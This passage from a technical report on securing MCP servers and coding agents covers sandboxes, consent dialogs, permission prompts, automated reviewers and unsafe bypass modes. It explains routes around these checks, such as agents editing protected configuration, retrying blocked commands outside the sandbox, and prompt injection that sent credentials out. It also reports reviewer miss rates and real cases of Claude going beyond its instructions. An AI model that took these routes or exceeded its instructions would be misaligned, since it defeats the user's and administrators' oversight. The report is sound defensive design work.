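Designers therefore have to consider which other programs read a writable folder and what they do with its contents. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to a fixed set of files even inside writable folders. These include the agent's own settings, the MCP configuration `.mcp.json`, shell startup files, editor settings and the scripts that Git runs automatically. Anthropic explains that without this protection, a command could give itself new permissions or add an MCP server that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox. The Cursor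 flaw described earlier worked this way.

Users cannot exempt individual files from this protection. They can turn it off only by disabling file isolation entirely, and a project's own settings cannot do that. In VS Code's per-server sandbox, a `denyWrite` rule for configuration files serves the same purpose. Putting the rule in the shared object applies it to every sandboxed server in the file. Limiting writes to a narrower folder is better still, since the rates server needs write access only to Maria's reports, which no program on her laptop runs as instructions.

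Exempting programs from the sandbox can give an agent a way around it. Claude Code lets users list commands that run outside the sandbox because they cannot work inside it. If such a command takes its instructions from a file in the working folder, the agent can edit the file and then run the command with the user's full access. Anthropic recommends keeping exceptions narrow, and suggests first granting access to the missing folder or domain, which often solves the problem without removing the sandbox.

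### What confinement costs

Sandboxes break ordinary software, often with misleading errors. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker does not work, and the testing tool Jest hangs unless the user turns off its file watcher. On macOS, several command-line tools written in Go, such as GitHub's `gh`, may fail to verify secure connections. Copying to the clipboard can also fail.

The network proxy causes the failures most likely to affect MCP servers. Only programs that support the proxy can reach the internet. Most database drivers open their own connections instead, so a server that uses one cannot reach its database, even on a permitted host. The error looks like an ordinary network fault. Other servers need smaller adjustments. In gradion-ai's example, the server's web library needs an additional component to use the proxy, and the rules have to permit the npm package registry as well as the one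 site that the server is meant to read.

Protecting files can have confusing side effects. Git may fail to merge changes if it has to replace a file that the sandbox protects. On Linux, if a protected file does not exist yet, Claude Code creates an empty one in its place. If the session crashes, the empty file remains and can prevent the user from saving settings. Copilot creates a folder at a blocked path that does not exist, so a user who blocks `.env`, the usual name for a file of secrets, before creating it will find a folder called `.env` instead.

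Masking credentials also causes compatibility problems, because the proxy has to decrypt requests to insert the real value. The program must accept the proxy's certificate, and some programs accept only certificates that their developers chose in advance. In Copilot, masking works for secrets in the headers of an HTTPS request, but not in its URL or body.

A sandbox usually reduces the number of approvals, but it adds new kinds. Claude Code asks the first time a command needs a new domain, and both Claude Code and Copilot may ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. These requests are harder to answer than most, because the user has to judge whether the command legitimately needs the blocked access. An organisation can avoid many of them by testing a server once and distributing the resulting rules.

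#### Uneven platforms

The same sandbox rules don't produce the same result on every computer. Microsoft's eXecution Container (MXC), the open-source software beneath Copilot's sandbox, comes closest to consistent results by translating a common policy into each operating system's own controls, but differences remain. For example, with outbound access on and no proxy in use, a Mac user can let a sandboxed command connect to a development server on the same machine. On Linux, the command has a private network and can connect directly only to servers it started.

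Copilot on Windows requires Windows 11 version 25H2 or 26H1 with particular updates. On Linux, it needs bubblewrap and a networking tool. Claude Code also needs bubblewrap, which Ubuntu 24.04 and later versions block until an administrator adds an exception. Inside a container, bubblewrap may fail to start unless the user selects a considerably weaker mode, which makes sense only if the container already provides the necessary protection.

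Clients differ in what they do when the sandbox is unavailable. By default, Claude Code continues without one, though an administrator can make it exit instead. Copilot refuses to run a command on Windows if the system cannot block access to a path that the user has denied. Refusal is the better default for launching MCP servers, because someone who wrote rules for a server has already decided that it should not run freely, and a missing Linux package should not override that decision.

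#### Leakage through permitted domains

A network rule that works correctly can still let a program send files out, because allowing a domain allows everything its service does, and a large service stores data for many people. If the sandbox allows `github.com`, a program can download code from it and may also be able to upload Maria's files to somebody else's account. Anthropic gives allowing `github.com` as its example of a rule that is too broad.

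A program can also sometimes evade the hostname check by disguising its real destination, because the proxy normally relies on the hostname the program supplies and does not decrypt the connection. An organisation that needs a stronger guarantee can install its own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but this brings back the certificate problems and gives the proxy's operator access to everything the sandboxed programs send.

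A simpler option for many local servers is to permit no domains at all. Maria's file server doesn't need the internet once it is on her disk, but her original entry starts it through `npx`, which contacts the package registry. If the entry starts a copy installed in advance instead, she can block the server's network access completely. The server could still damage her reports, but it would have no direct connection for sending them elsewhere.

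## Asking the user before installation and before an action

A sandbox can keep Maria's file server inside her reports folder, but it can't determine whether she wants the server at all, or whether she wants it to delete last year's reports. A client can ask her before installation whether a program may run on her computer, and before a tool call whether the running program may carry out that one action for the model.

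Maria's agreement to install the server doesn't cover every deletion the model may later request. If she refuses a deletion, the server keeps running and, without a sandbox, could still delete the file by itself.

### Consent before installation

Some clients let people add an MCP server by clicking a button or link. In older versions of VS Code, that click also ran the server's command at once, according to den.dev's *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt*, a post on Den Delimarsky's blog. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed a rule against this in July 2025. The proposal, known as SEP-1024, is now final. Before a client with one-click installation runs any command to install or configure a local server, it must:

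- show the exact command with all its arguments, without truncation;
- warn that the operation may be dangerous;
- wait for the user to approve by an affirmative action, such as clicking a button;
- let the user cancel, and go no further without consent.

Delimarsky argues that a silent installation gives people no chance to notice a harmful command, and that many have become too comfortable running anything labelled "MCP server". He accepts that a consent dialog adds friction. VS Code and Cursor already had such dialogs when he wrote the proposal, but the specification contained no instruction for other developers to add one.

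He rates the effect on compatibility as low because the messages between client and server stay the same, installed servers keep working, and only client developers have to make changes. This is accurate, but because the messages stay the same, a server cannot detect whether the client showed a dialog, so nothing in the protocol enforces the rule.

The proposal lists three remaining risks: users may approve a malicious command despite the warning, an attacker may make a command look legitimate, and a client may implement the dialog badly. Its proposed mitigations are clear warnings, further research and additional layers of protection such as sandboxing and signatures. Delimarsky writes on his blog that he expects people to click through permission screens, and he calls sandboxing "the biggest win".

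Sandboxing is nevertheless optional. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance requires the dialog for one-click installation but only recommends the other protections. These include highlighting dangerous commands, warning that the server has the same privileges as the client, running the server in a sandbox, and letting users grant it more access when needed. A client can therefore show the dialog, give the server all of Maria's privileges, and still meet every mandatory requirement.

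The mandatory part also has gaps. It covers only one-click installation, so it doesn't apply to Maria, who typed her entry into the configuration file by hand. It requires the client to show arguments but doesn't mention environment variables, some of which change what a program loads. NHIMG, a site about managing the identities of software and AI agents, points out that if users can't see these values, the client may launch a different configuration from the one they approved.

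Maria can learn little about the code a command will fetch, even if she sees the complete command. A more useful dialog would show the publisher, version, folder and network access in plain language, with the full command below. If any of these changed later, the client would ask again.

### Which tool calls need approval

A client can handle tool calls in four main ways, and many products combine them.

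| Approach | What the user sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | A prompt for each action | Harmless requests greatly outnumber dangerous ones |
| Ask only about risky calls | A prompt when a rule or label marks the call as risky | A dangerous call with the wrong label runs unseen |
| Ask once per session | A prompt the first time the model uses a tool | Later calls may do something quite different |
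| Have a second model review calls | Usually nothing | The reviewer makes mistakes that the user may not notice |

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended towards the extremes of frequent prompts or automated review that users could neither see into nor control much. In May and June 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance.

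Asking for approval once per session works well for a tool whose calls are all alike, such as one that lists a folder. It is riskier for a tool that moves files. If Maria approves moving one report, the model could move every other file in the folder without further approval. A client can reduce this risk by limiting her approval to particular files or to one batch that it shows her first.

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of the second-model approach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three steps. First, calls run immediately if the user's own rules allow them or if they use a tool from a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search. Second, edits to files inside the project also run, because developers can review them through version control. Third, everything else, including shell commands and calls to external tools, goes to a second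 model.

That model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, it reviews the same information again and writes out its reasoning before making a final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. The agent therefore cannot argue it into a bad decision, and a prompt injection in a file does not reach it directly. But the model sometimes can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the model can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a search result or made it up.

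When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. In an unattended run, there is nobody to ask, so Claude Code stops.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, Anthropic said it would extend this to most Claude apps.

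### Who decides that a call is risky

A server can label its own tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) describes four yes-or-no hints for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. If a server gives no hints, the default values describe a tool that makes destructive changes and reaches outside systems.

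Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, describes how OpenAI's Codex command-line tool uses the hints that servers provide about their tools. Codex may automatically approve a tool marked read-only, and always asks the user about one marked destructive. This is convenient when the server is honest, but a malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. According to Vaughan, Codex checks the read-only hint first, so the false label could be enough to avoid a prompt.

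Even an accurate annotation describes a tool only in general. A tool that writes files has the same annotation whether it saves a new spreadsheet or overwrites the only copy of a contract. The Model Context Protocol project still lists the relationship between annotations and human approval as an open question. Until the project settles it, a client can safely let an unknown server's annotations add approval prompts but not remove them.

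Someone else then has to classify the tools. An administrator can do this while reviewing a server, which is probably the most reliable method for a small catalogue. For a larger one, a language model can classify the tools from their descriptions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built such a classifier and compared its labels with those of three human annotators. On 100 previously unseen tools, its labels for the main action matched theirs 90% of the time.

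The classifier is not accurate enough to serve as a security boundary. When Yan simulated a rule that blocked a whole category of tools, the classifier let through 14% of those it should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but created more unnecessary prompts. The classifier also gave different action labels to half of the ten most difficult tools when it read them repeatedly. Yan used ordinary descriptions, so a server that deliberately misled the classifier could do more damage.

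### Whether people read the prompts

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, then put the figure at 97% in August 2026. It didn't say how many users or prompts either figure was based on. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do reject some kinds of request more often.

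Anthropic tested this directly with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

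Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the commands it missed, and neither caught the other 110. Anthropic published these results to support its new default, and the testers had none of their own files at risk. Even if people rejected three times as many dangerous commands on their own computers, they would still approve most of them.

Surveys by university researchers also suggest that many people pay little attention to what they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. More developers (36%) did this for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools than for any other type, and this type is also the riskiest for MCP users. Developers who carefully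 reviewed the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. People may overstate how carefully they read, so these figures are probably optimistic. Most respondents (76.6%) looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

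The results support showing people something concrete to check. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. A client could show Maria which files it is about to delete and whether she can restore them. Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing refusal of one action from refusal of the whole approach, so that an agent doesn't try another way to do what the user has rejected.

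### Whether fewer prompts improve decisions

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, but gives no sample size, period or method. The figure is plausible because a sandboxed command that stays within its limits needs no approval. The reduction doesn't show that people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

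Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve every action, and a second saw only the ten that a model forwarded to them. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

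| Group | Average prompts | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Saw only actions passed on by a model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in the third group chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when prompted. The study took about 11 minutes, which may be too short to cause fatigue, and Yan assigned some people to that group without randomisation. The result is still some evidence against the idea that people will refuse more just because a client asks less often.

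#### A hypothetical example

This hypothetical calculation borrows some rates from the studies above. Suppose a developer receives 100 prompts a day, one of them for a harmful action. Over 100 working days, that makes 10,000 prompts, 100 of them for harmful actions. The developer approves 95% of those 100, as the testers did late in their sessions. The client then removes 84% of all prompts as routine.

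| Situation | Prompts | Harmful actions approved | Harmful actions run without a prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client shows every prompt | 10,000 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| It removes routine prompts, and attention stays the same | 1,600 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| It removes routine prompts, and approval of harmful ones falls to 83% | 1,600 | 83 | 0 | 83 |
| As above, but it mistakes ten harmful requests for routine ones | 1,600 | 75 | 10 | 85 |

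If *H* is the number of harmful requests, *m* the share that the client mistakes for routine and runs without asking, and *a* the share of the rest that the user approves, the number that run is *H* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*). Removing harmless prompts reduces this number only if it lowers *a*, and the benefit disappears if *m* rises too far.

Reducing the number of prompts can leave a careful user worse off. Suppose a user refuses 60% of harmful requests. If the client shows all of 100 harmful requests, 40 run. If it wrongly treats ten of them as routine and runs them without asking, and the user is no more attentive to the other 90, 46 run. The way the client removes prompts also matters, because a sandbox still limits an action that runs without a prompt, whereas a standing permission lets it run with the user's full access.

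### How often automated reviewers are wrong

A second model can reduce harm without relying on the user's attention, but its error rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic published these results for an early version of auto mode:

| Actions tested | Sample | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions | 52 | Allowed 17% |
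| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

The 17% represents about nine actions, so it is a rough estimate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully, and recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

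In a later test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the models themselves provided nearly all the resistance. With permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

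Automated reviewers did much worse in an independent test with vague instructions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three agents 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as a request to clean up old files that didn't specify whose. They recorded which actions outside the intended scope each product's reviewer approved, then resubmitted the same actions with a sentence stating the permitted scope.

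| Product | Actions outside the scope | Approved with the original request | Approved with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% |

The reviewers erred mainly because they lacked information. For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor the tools' output contained the rule that made the action wrong. A stronger model did not reliably help. Adding a sentence that stated the scope also cut the share of permitted actions that the reviewers blocked. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with that sentence, none proposed an action outside the scope.

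This explains much of the gap between 54% here and 11% in the study with paid testers, where the commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted. If Maria asks an agent to "delete the old reports" in a folder she shares with Tom, a reviewer can't tell from her words alone that his must stay. A client could ask her whose reports she means before the work starts, which would probably help more than a prompt for each deletion. However, the test used complete and correct scope statements, and real users will leave things out.

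### When permission does not make a launch safe

The coding-agent makers replied to OX Security that the user had approved the change. This defence works only if the user sees the request before anything runs and understands what it will do.

Sometimes an agent asks for consent too late. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which code ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted a project. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could contain a command that ran automatically. The wording of the trust dialog made no difference, because the command ran before the dialog appeared. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or acting on a project's settings.

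In a web application such as LangFlow, the operator bears the risk but may never see a request. Approval from the visitor who supplied the command would not protect the operator, so consent has to come from the operator.

Users may also approve something they don't understand. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to send credentials to an outsider. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeated trials. Because the instruction came from the user, comparing Claude's actions with the user's wishes would have revealed nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped this.

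The company reached a similar conclusion about Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Its users often can't read shell commands, so Anthropic confined the agent's work to a virtual machine instead of relying on their approval. It later moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because servers inside were harder to audit, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and could not reach databases and other programs on the user's computer.

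Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user chooses to install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. That is reasonable in a company with someone qualified to review them. Maria has no administrator, so she would have to judge the server herself. But Anthropic built the virtual machine because it did not expect people like her to judge a shell command.

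## Designing an explicit unsafe mode

Launch restrictions, sandboxes and approval prompts all block some legitimate work. Suppose Maria's colleague Tom is fixing a bug in the file server. A whole-command allowlist will block the launch command once he adds a debugging option to it, and a sandbox may stop an unusual database tool from connecting. A job he leaves running overnight will stop at the first approval prompt.

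An unsafe mode is a named setting, off by default, that removes a protection when someone deliberately turns it on. It lets the user keep working, and colleagues can look for the setting to find out which protections the user has removed.

Overnight jobs often need less than this, because they have to run without prompts but can still have limits. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode refuses every call that would otherwise cause a prompt, so the agent can do only what needs no approval or what Tom has approved in advance. Codex can combine a "never ask" policy with a read-only sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

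Removing the limits as well is easiest to justify on a disposable machine, such as a container that Tom deletes after the job. Codex's own sandbox may not work inside a Docker container, so OpenAI suggests letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex with full access inside it. This protects Tom's laptop but not what he puts in the container. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted code. Anthropic tells users to use its equivalent mode only in isolated environments without internet access.

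### The flag that OX Security proposed

OX Security suggested adding one argument to the SDK call that starts a local server. With the earlier example's file name, it would look like this:

```python
StdioServerParameters(
    command="python",
    args=["report_server.py"],
    allow_unsafe_command_execution=True,
)
```

The flag would not make a command safe. OX Security describes it as an acknowledgement that the application now runs in a "dangerous mode", in which the developer must still check the input. Bustan, the company's research lead, told bdtechtalks that the flag's name should also make clear that users must not be able to supply the command.

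The bdtechtalks article recommends making such a flag mandatory whenever launch arguments are dynamic, meaning that the application works them out while running. It argues that audit teams and security linters, which check source code without running it, could then search for dangerous modes. At present, a linter has to work out whether a value from a web form can reach the launcher, perhaps through several files and a library such as LangChain's adapter. With the flag, a text search would be enough. An auditor could list every use of the flag in a company's code and ask who supplies each command, and the company's build system could reject any new use until a security engineer had approved it.

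This is the best argument for the flag, and it holds even if developers set it without much thought, because the search still finds a flag that someone copied from a tutorial.

An SDK can't tell a dynamic value from a fixed one, so it would have to require the flag for every command that is not in a manifest. That would catch all the dynamic commands but also many harmless ones, and the more harmless results there are, the less useful a search for the flag becomes. The flag must also be a literal `True` in the source code. If the application reads it from the same request or configuration entry as the command, an outsider can set both. llmist's `trust` setting has the same weakness.

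### Unsafe modes in current products

Several coding agents already have unsafe modes that remove checks on what the agent does, whereas OX Security's flag concerns which programs the client may start. These modes can still affect which programs start. Claude Code normally protects `.mcp.json`, which contains launch commands, but its bypass mode lets the agent edit that file without asking. This reopens the route that Cursor's developers had to close, from an ordinary file edit to a new server.

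The table draws on documentation from the four vendors, including Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* and Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | VS Code with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the mode | `bypassPermissions` | Full access | YOLO mode | "Allow all", or global auto-approval |
| What it removes | Prompts and most safety checks, including those on the agent's own settings | The sandbox and all approvals | Approval of every action | Confirmation of every tool call |
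| How long it lasts | One session, or every session if the user saves it as the default | One run, or longer if the user saves the settings | One run | One session, or until someone turns off the global setting |
| Who can set it | Whoever starts the session | Whoever starts Codex or edits its settings | Whoever starts the program, on the command line only | The user, at any time |
| Can an administrator forbid it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and Google does so by default for enterprise users | Yes |

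The modes differ most in whether they keep the sandbox on. In VS Code, the sandbox is a separate setting, so it still limits terminal commands after the user chooses "Allow all", though it doesn't cover every tool. Codex's `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` flag turns off both approvals and the sandbox. It also switches web search from stored pages to live ones by default, which exposes the agent to more prompt injection. A user who only wanted to stop the approval prompts might not expect that.

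Claude Code falls between them. Its sandbox stays active in bypass mode, but by default the agent can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode that retry can run without a prompt. A user who relies on the sandbox therefore has to turn on a strict setting that prevents such retries.

Claude Code's bypass also keeps a few checks. Rules that forbid an action or explicitly require a prompt still apply. If the agent tries to delete the user's home folder or another critical location, Claude Code asks first. In a terminal, if no one answers within two minutes, it refuses the deletion so that an unattended job can continue with something else. Anthropic cautions that this deletion check can miss some commands and does not replace a sandbox.

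#### How firmly an administrator can forbid the mode

In June, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that blocks the permission bypass in VS Code and the Copilot command-line tool. It blocks the command-line options `--yolo` and `--allow-all`, but GitHub notes that it does not block narrower ones such as `--allow-all-tools` and `--allow-all-paths`. Administrators who turn it on may therefore be wrong to assume that the prompts are compulsory.

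Codex handles this better because the administrator lists the permitted sandbox modes and approval policies, and anything not listed is unavailable. If a user asks for a forbidden value, Codex falls back to a permitted one and notifies the user, according to OpenAI. The administrator can also allow looser sandbox modes on certain machines, such as build servers, by matching their names, though OpenAI warns that a matching name does not prove a machine's identity. If Codex cannot download the rules, it runs without them, so an organisation that depends on the ban should also install the rules on each computer.

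Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* for Gemini CLI distinguishes central controls, which users cannot change locally, from system settings files, which a user with enough privileges can edit. Strict Mode, which blocks YOLO mode, is a central control. A settings reference hosted by Mintlify also lists a local setting that disables YOLO mode even if someone requests it on the command line. This setting is off by default, so it protects only people who enable it.

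A ban on the bypass also has to cover every agent people can run. For example, Copilot's ban does not extend to the Claude and Codex agents if an administrator allows them in VS Code.

### One switch or several

An unsafe mode should have a separate switch for each protection, so that the others still apply if someone makes a mistake with one. For example, if Tom needs to run a command that is not on the list of allowed commands, he should be able to lift the launch restriction and keep the sandbox, because his server doesn't need to read Maria's tax records.

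Codex has two underlying settings that a user can change independently. One determines what a command can reach, and the other determines when Codex has to ask for approval. OpenAI also gives separate names to two network exceptions, `dangerously_allow_all_unix_sockets` and `dangerously_allow_non_loopback_proxy`. The names are ugly, but they make clear what the user is giving up, and one search for "dangerously" finds both. The short alias `--yolo` is easier to type than the full flag, but it doesn't mention the sandbox, and a search for "dangerously" won't find it.

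Claude Code uses a second switch for a small group of especially harmful actions. To remove the prompt for dangerous deletions, the user must turn on the bypass and also set the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` before starting the program. Claude Code ignores the variable if it comes from a settings file or if the user has a rule that denies or asks about shell commands, among other conditions. Few people will turn this on by accident, but there are enough conditions that someone with a good reason may struggle to make it work.

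Each extra switch adds a setting to explain and more combinations to test. Many users will choose a single switch that turns off every protection because it is certain to fix their problem. An error message can help by naming only the protection that caused the failure. If the launch list blocked Tom's server, the message should offer an exception to the list and not mention the sandbox.

### Scope and expiry

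VS Code lets users skip approvals for one session or in every workspace. Microsoft recommends the session setting unless a user needs global approval. With global approval, a choice that a user made for their own test project would also remove the prompts when they open a stranger's code.

For MCP, an exception for one server is usually narrower still. In Gemini CLI, an administrator can mark one server on a list of remote servers as trusted, and its tools then run without approval while other servers keep their prompts. The administrator's value replaces the user's, so a user can't extend the exception. Google's list does not support servers started by a local command, but the same administrator control would suit them.

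An unsafe mode should expire automatically because users will remember to turn it on when their work depends on it, but nothing will remind them to turn it off. Gemini CLI mostly solves this by requiring users to request YOLO mode each time they start the program. Limiting permission to a session is less reliable than it seems. In VS Code, an approval for "this session" can still apply after the user closes the window and later resumes the session.

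A clock gives a firmer limit. The record below is a hypothetical exception for Tom's server, in an invented format:

```json
{
  "server": "reports-dev",
  "allow_unlisted_command": true,
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["/Users/tom/file-server/index.js", "--debug"],
  "sandbox": "on",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z",
  "reason": "Folder listing omits some files"
}
```

The exception covers one command with fixed arguments, and the sandbox stays on. It contains no hash of the code, because Tom will edit `index.js` many times during the afternoon and each edit would cancel the approval. The expiry time partly makes up for the missing hash. At six o'clock the client should stop the server and refuse to restart it, since a running program does not lose its privileges when a record expires. For an overnight job, it is better for the exception to expire when the job ends, because a fixed time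 might arrive halfway through.

### Visible status and logs

A warning when someone turns the mode on is useful, but users may see it only once. Claude Code shows a dialog the first time a user starts an interactive session with the bypass available, and exits if the user declines. If the user accepts, it saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions. VS Code also warns only on first use. After that, users depend on what the screen shows while they work. Claude Code's status bar displays "bypass permissions on" while the mode is active, which helps someone returning to an open session.

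The display should also show any effect the unsafe mode has while it is available but inactive. One Claude Code option adds the bypass to the list of modes without activating it. In a terminal, however, having the bypass available weakens plan mode, in which the agent is supposed to propose changes without making them. Claude Code still instructs the agent not to edit anything, but no longer blocks most edits if the agent tries. If the bypass and auto mode are both enabled, users who cycle through the modes with the keyboard shortcut pass through the bypass before reaching auto mode. A designer can avoid both problems by ensuring that the unsafe mode has no effect while inactive and by giving it a separate control.

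Nobody is watching the status bar during an overnight job, so a log has to record the mode. Codex can do this, but its monitoring is off by default. When monitoring is on, Codex records the sandbox and approval settings at the start of each conversation, then each decision about a tool call and whether it came from the user or the configuration. These records would let Tom's company work out later whether a person had approved a harmful action or a setting had allowed it.

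Claude Code can also export permission decisions and changes of mode. Soldani notes that each event carries an identifier for the prompt that led to it, so an auditor can reconstruct everything that followed from one instruction. An agent with full access could alter a log on the same computer, so the client should send the events to a machine that the agent can't write to. The logs may contain private material. Codex leaves out the text of users' prompts by default.

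### Keeping the switch away from projects and agents

A downloaded project comes with its own settings files. If one of them could turn on an unsafe mode, the project's author would decide how well the user's computer is protected. Claude Code therefore ignores `bypassPermissions` in a project's settings and starts the session in its ordinary manual mode. Gemini CLI allows YOLO mode to be turned on only from the command line, so no settings file can enable it.

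Codex loads a project's settings only if the user has trusted that project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. This protects Tom from a project he has just downloaded, but it protects him less well if he trusts a project and its author later changes the settings. ARMO, Hirschberg's company, points to direnv, a tool that loads settings for each folder, as a stricter model. Direnv ties approval to the settings file's contents and asks for approval again after any edit.

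The agent should not be able to turn on unsafe mode either, because prompt injection can influence what it does. Claude Code users cannot enter bypass mode from a session that began without it enabled. They have to restart, which gives them a moment to reconsider if something the agent read has led it to recommend the change. In auto mode, the reviewing model also blocks attempts to launch another agent without approvals or a sandbox, or to operate Claude Code's own interface by sending it keystrokes. These blocks are less certain than the restart rule because they depend on a model's judgement.

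Once the bypass is on, the agent can edit the settings that later sessions will use, so a mode that Tom meant to use for an hour could have lasting effects. Claude Code has an optional restriction that stops the agent's editing tools from changing settings files in any mode, and an unsafe mode should ideally keep such a restriction on by default. The safest place for a record of exceptions is a folder that the agent's user account cannot write to. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in bypass mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox. Without a sandbox, an agent with those rights could change even the files that Tom's company uses to control it.

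Project files can't set a command-line flag, but any program running under Tom's account can start the agent with one. In 2025, malware used unsafe flags to start coding agents already installed on victims' computers. An organisation can reduce this risk by allowing unsafe mode only for people who need it, and only on disposable machines.

### Whether the override becomes normal

The main objection to an unsafe mode is that people will leave it on. The usual reply is that, without one, people will remove protections in ways that are harder to see. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on both points from OpenAI's own use of Codex.

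Before April 2026, Codex users had to choose between Full Access and a default mode that required frequent approvals. The researchers report that frustrated users switched to Full Access, which supports the objection. Others kept the default mode but wrote very broad exceptions to it. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex in its `--yolo` mode.

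These exceptions fit the reply's prediction, since a user with such a rule appears to be in the protected mode. But the users who wrote them already had an official override, Full Access. They still weakened the default quietly, perhaps because Full Access removed far more protection than they wanted. Someone who only needs to run Python scripts without interruption has no reason to give up the whole sandbox, which is another argument for narrow exceptions with clear names.

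The evidence is limited to one company's staff, who are probably more skilled and less patient than most users. Trębacz and colleagues do not report how many people they observed, what share used Full Access, or how large the minority was. A scan of saved configurations can't show how many people use unsafe modes either, because a flag typed on the command line isn't saved there. The 2.5% of setups with very broad shell permissions in *Scanning the Harness* therefore reflects only saved exceptions.

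OpenAI responded by adding a third choice, in which a second model reviews actions that would leave the sandbox. The researchers illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Approved by the reviewing model | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

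With the reviewer, only three of the 720 actions outside the sandbox interrupted someone, whereas all of them would have in the manual mode. Most of the text that Codex Desktop processed within OpenAI soon came from sessions that used the reviewer. That suggests people will accept a protected mode if it rarely interrupts them, although the figure measures text, not users, and a few long automated sessions can account for much of it. In artificial tests, the reviewer missed about one in ten cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. It is a better choice than Full Access for everyday work, but it does not replace a sandbox around a server from an unknown publisher.

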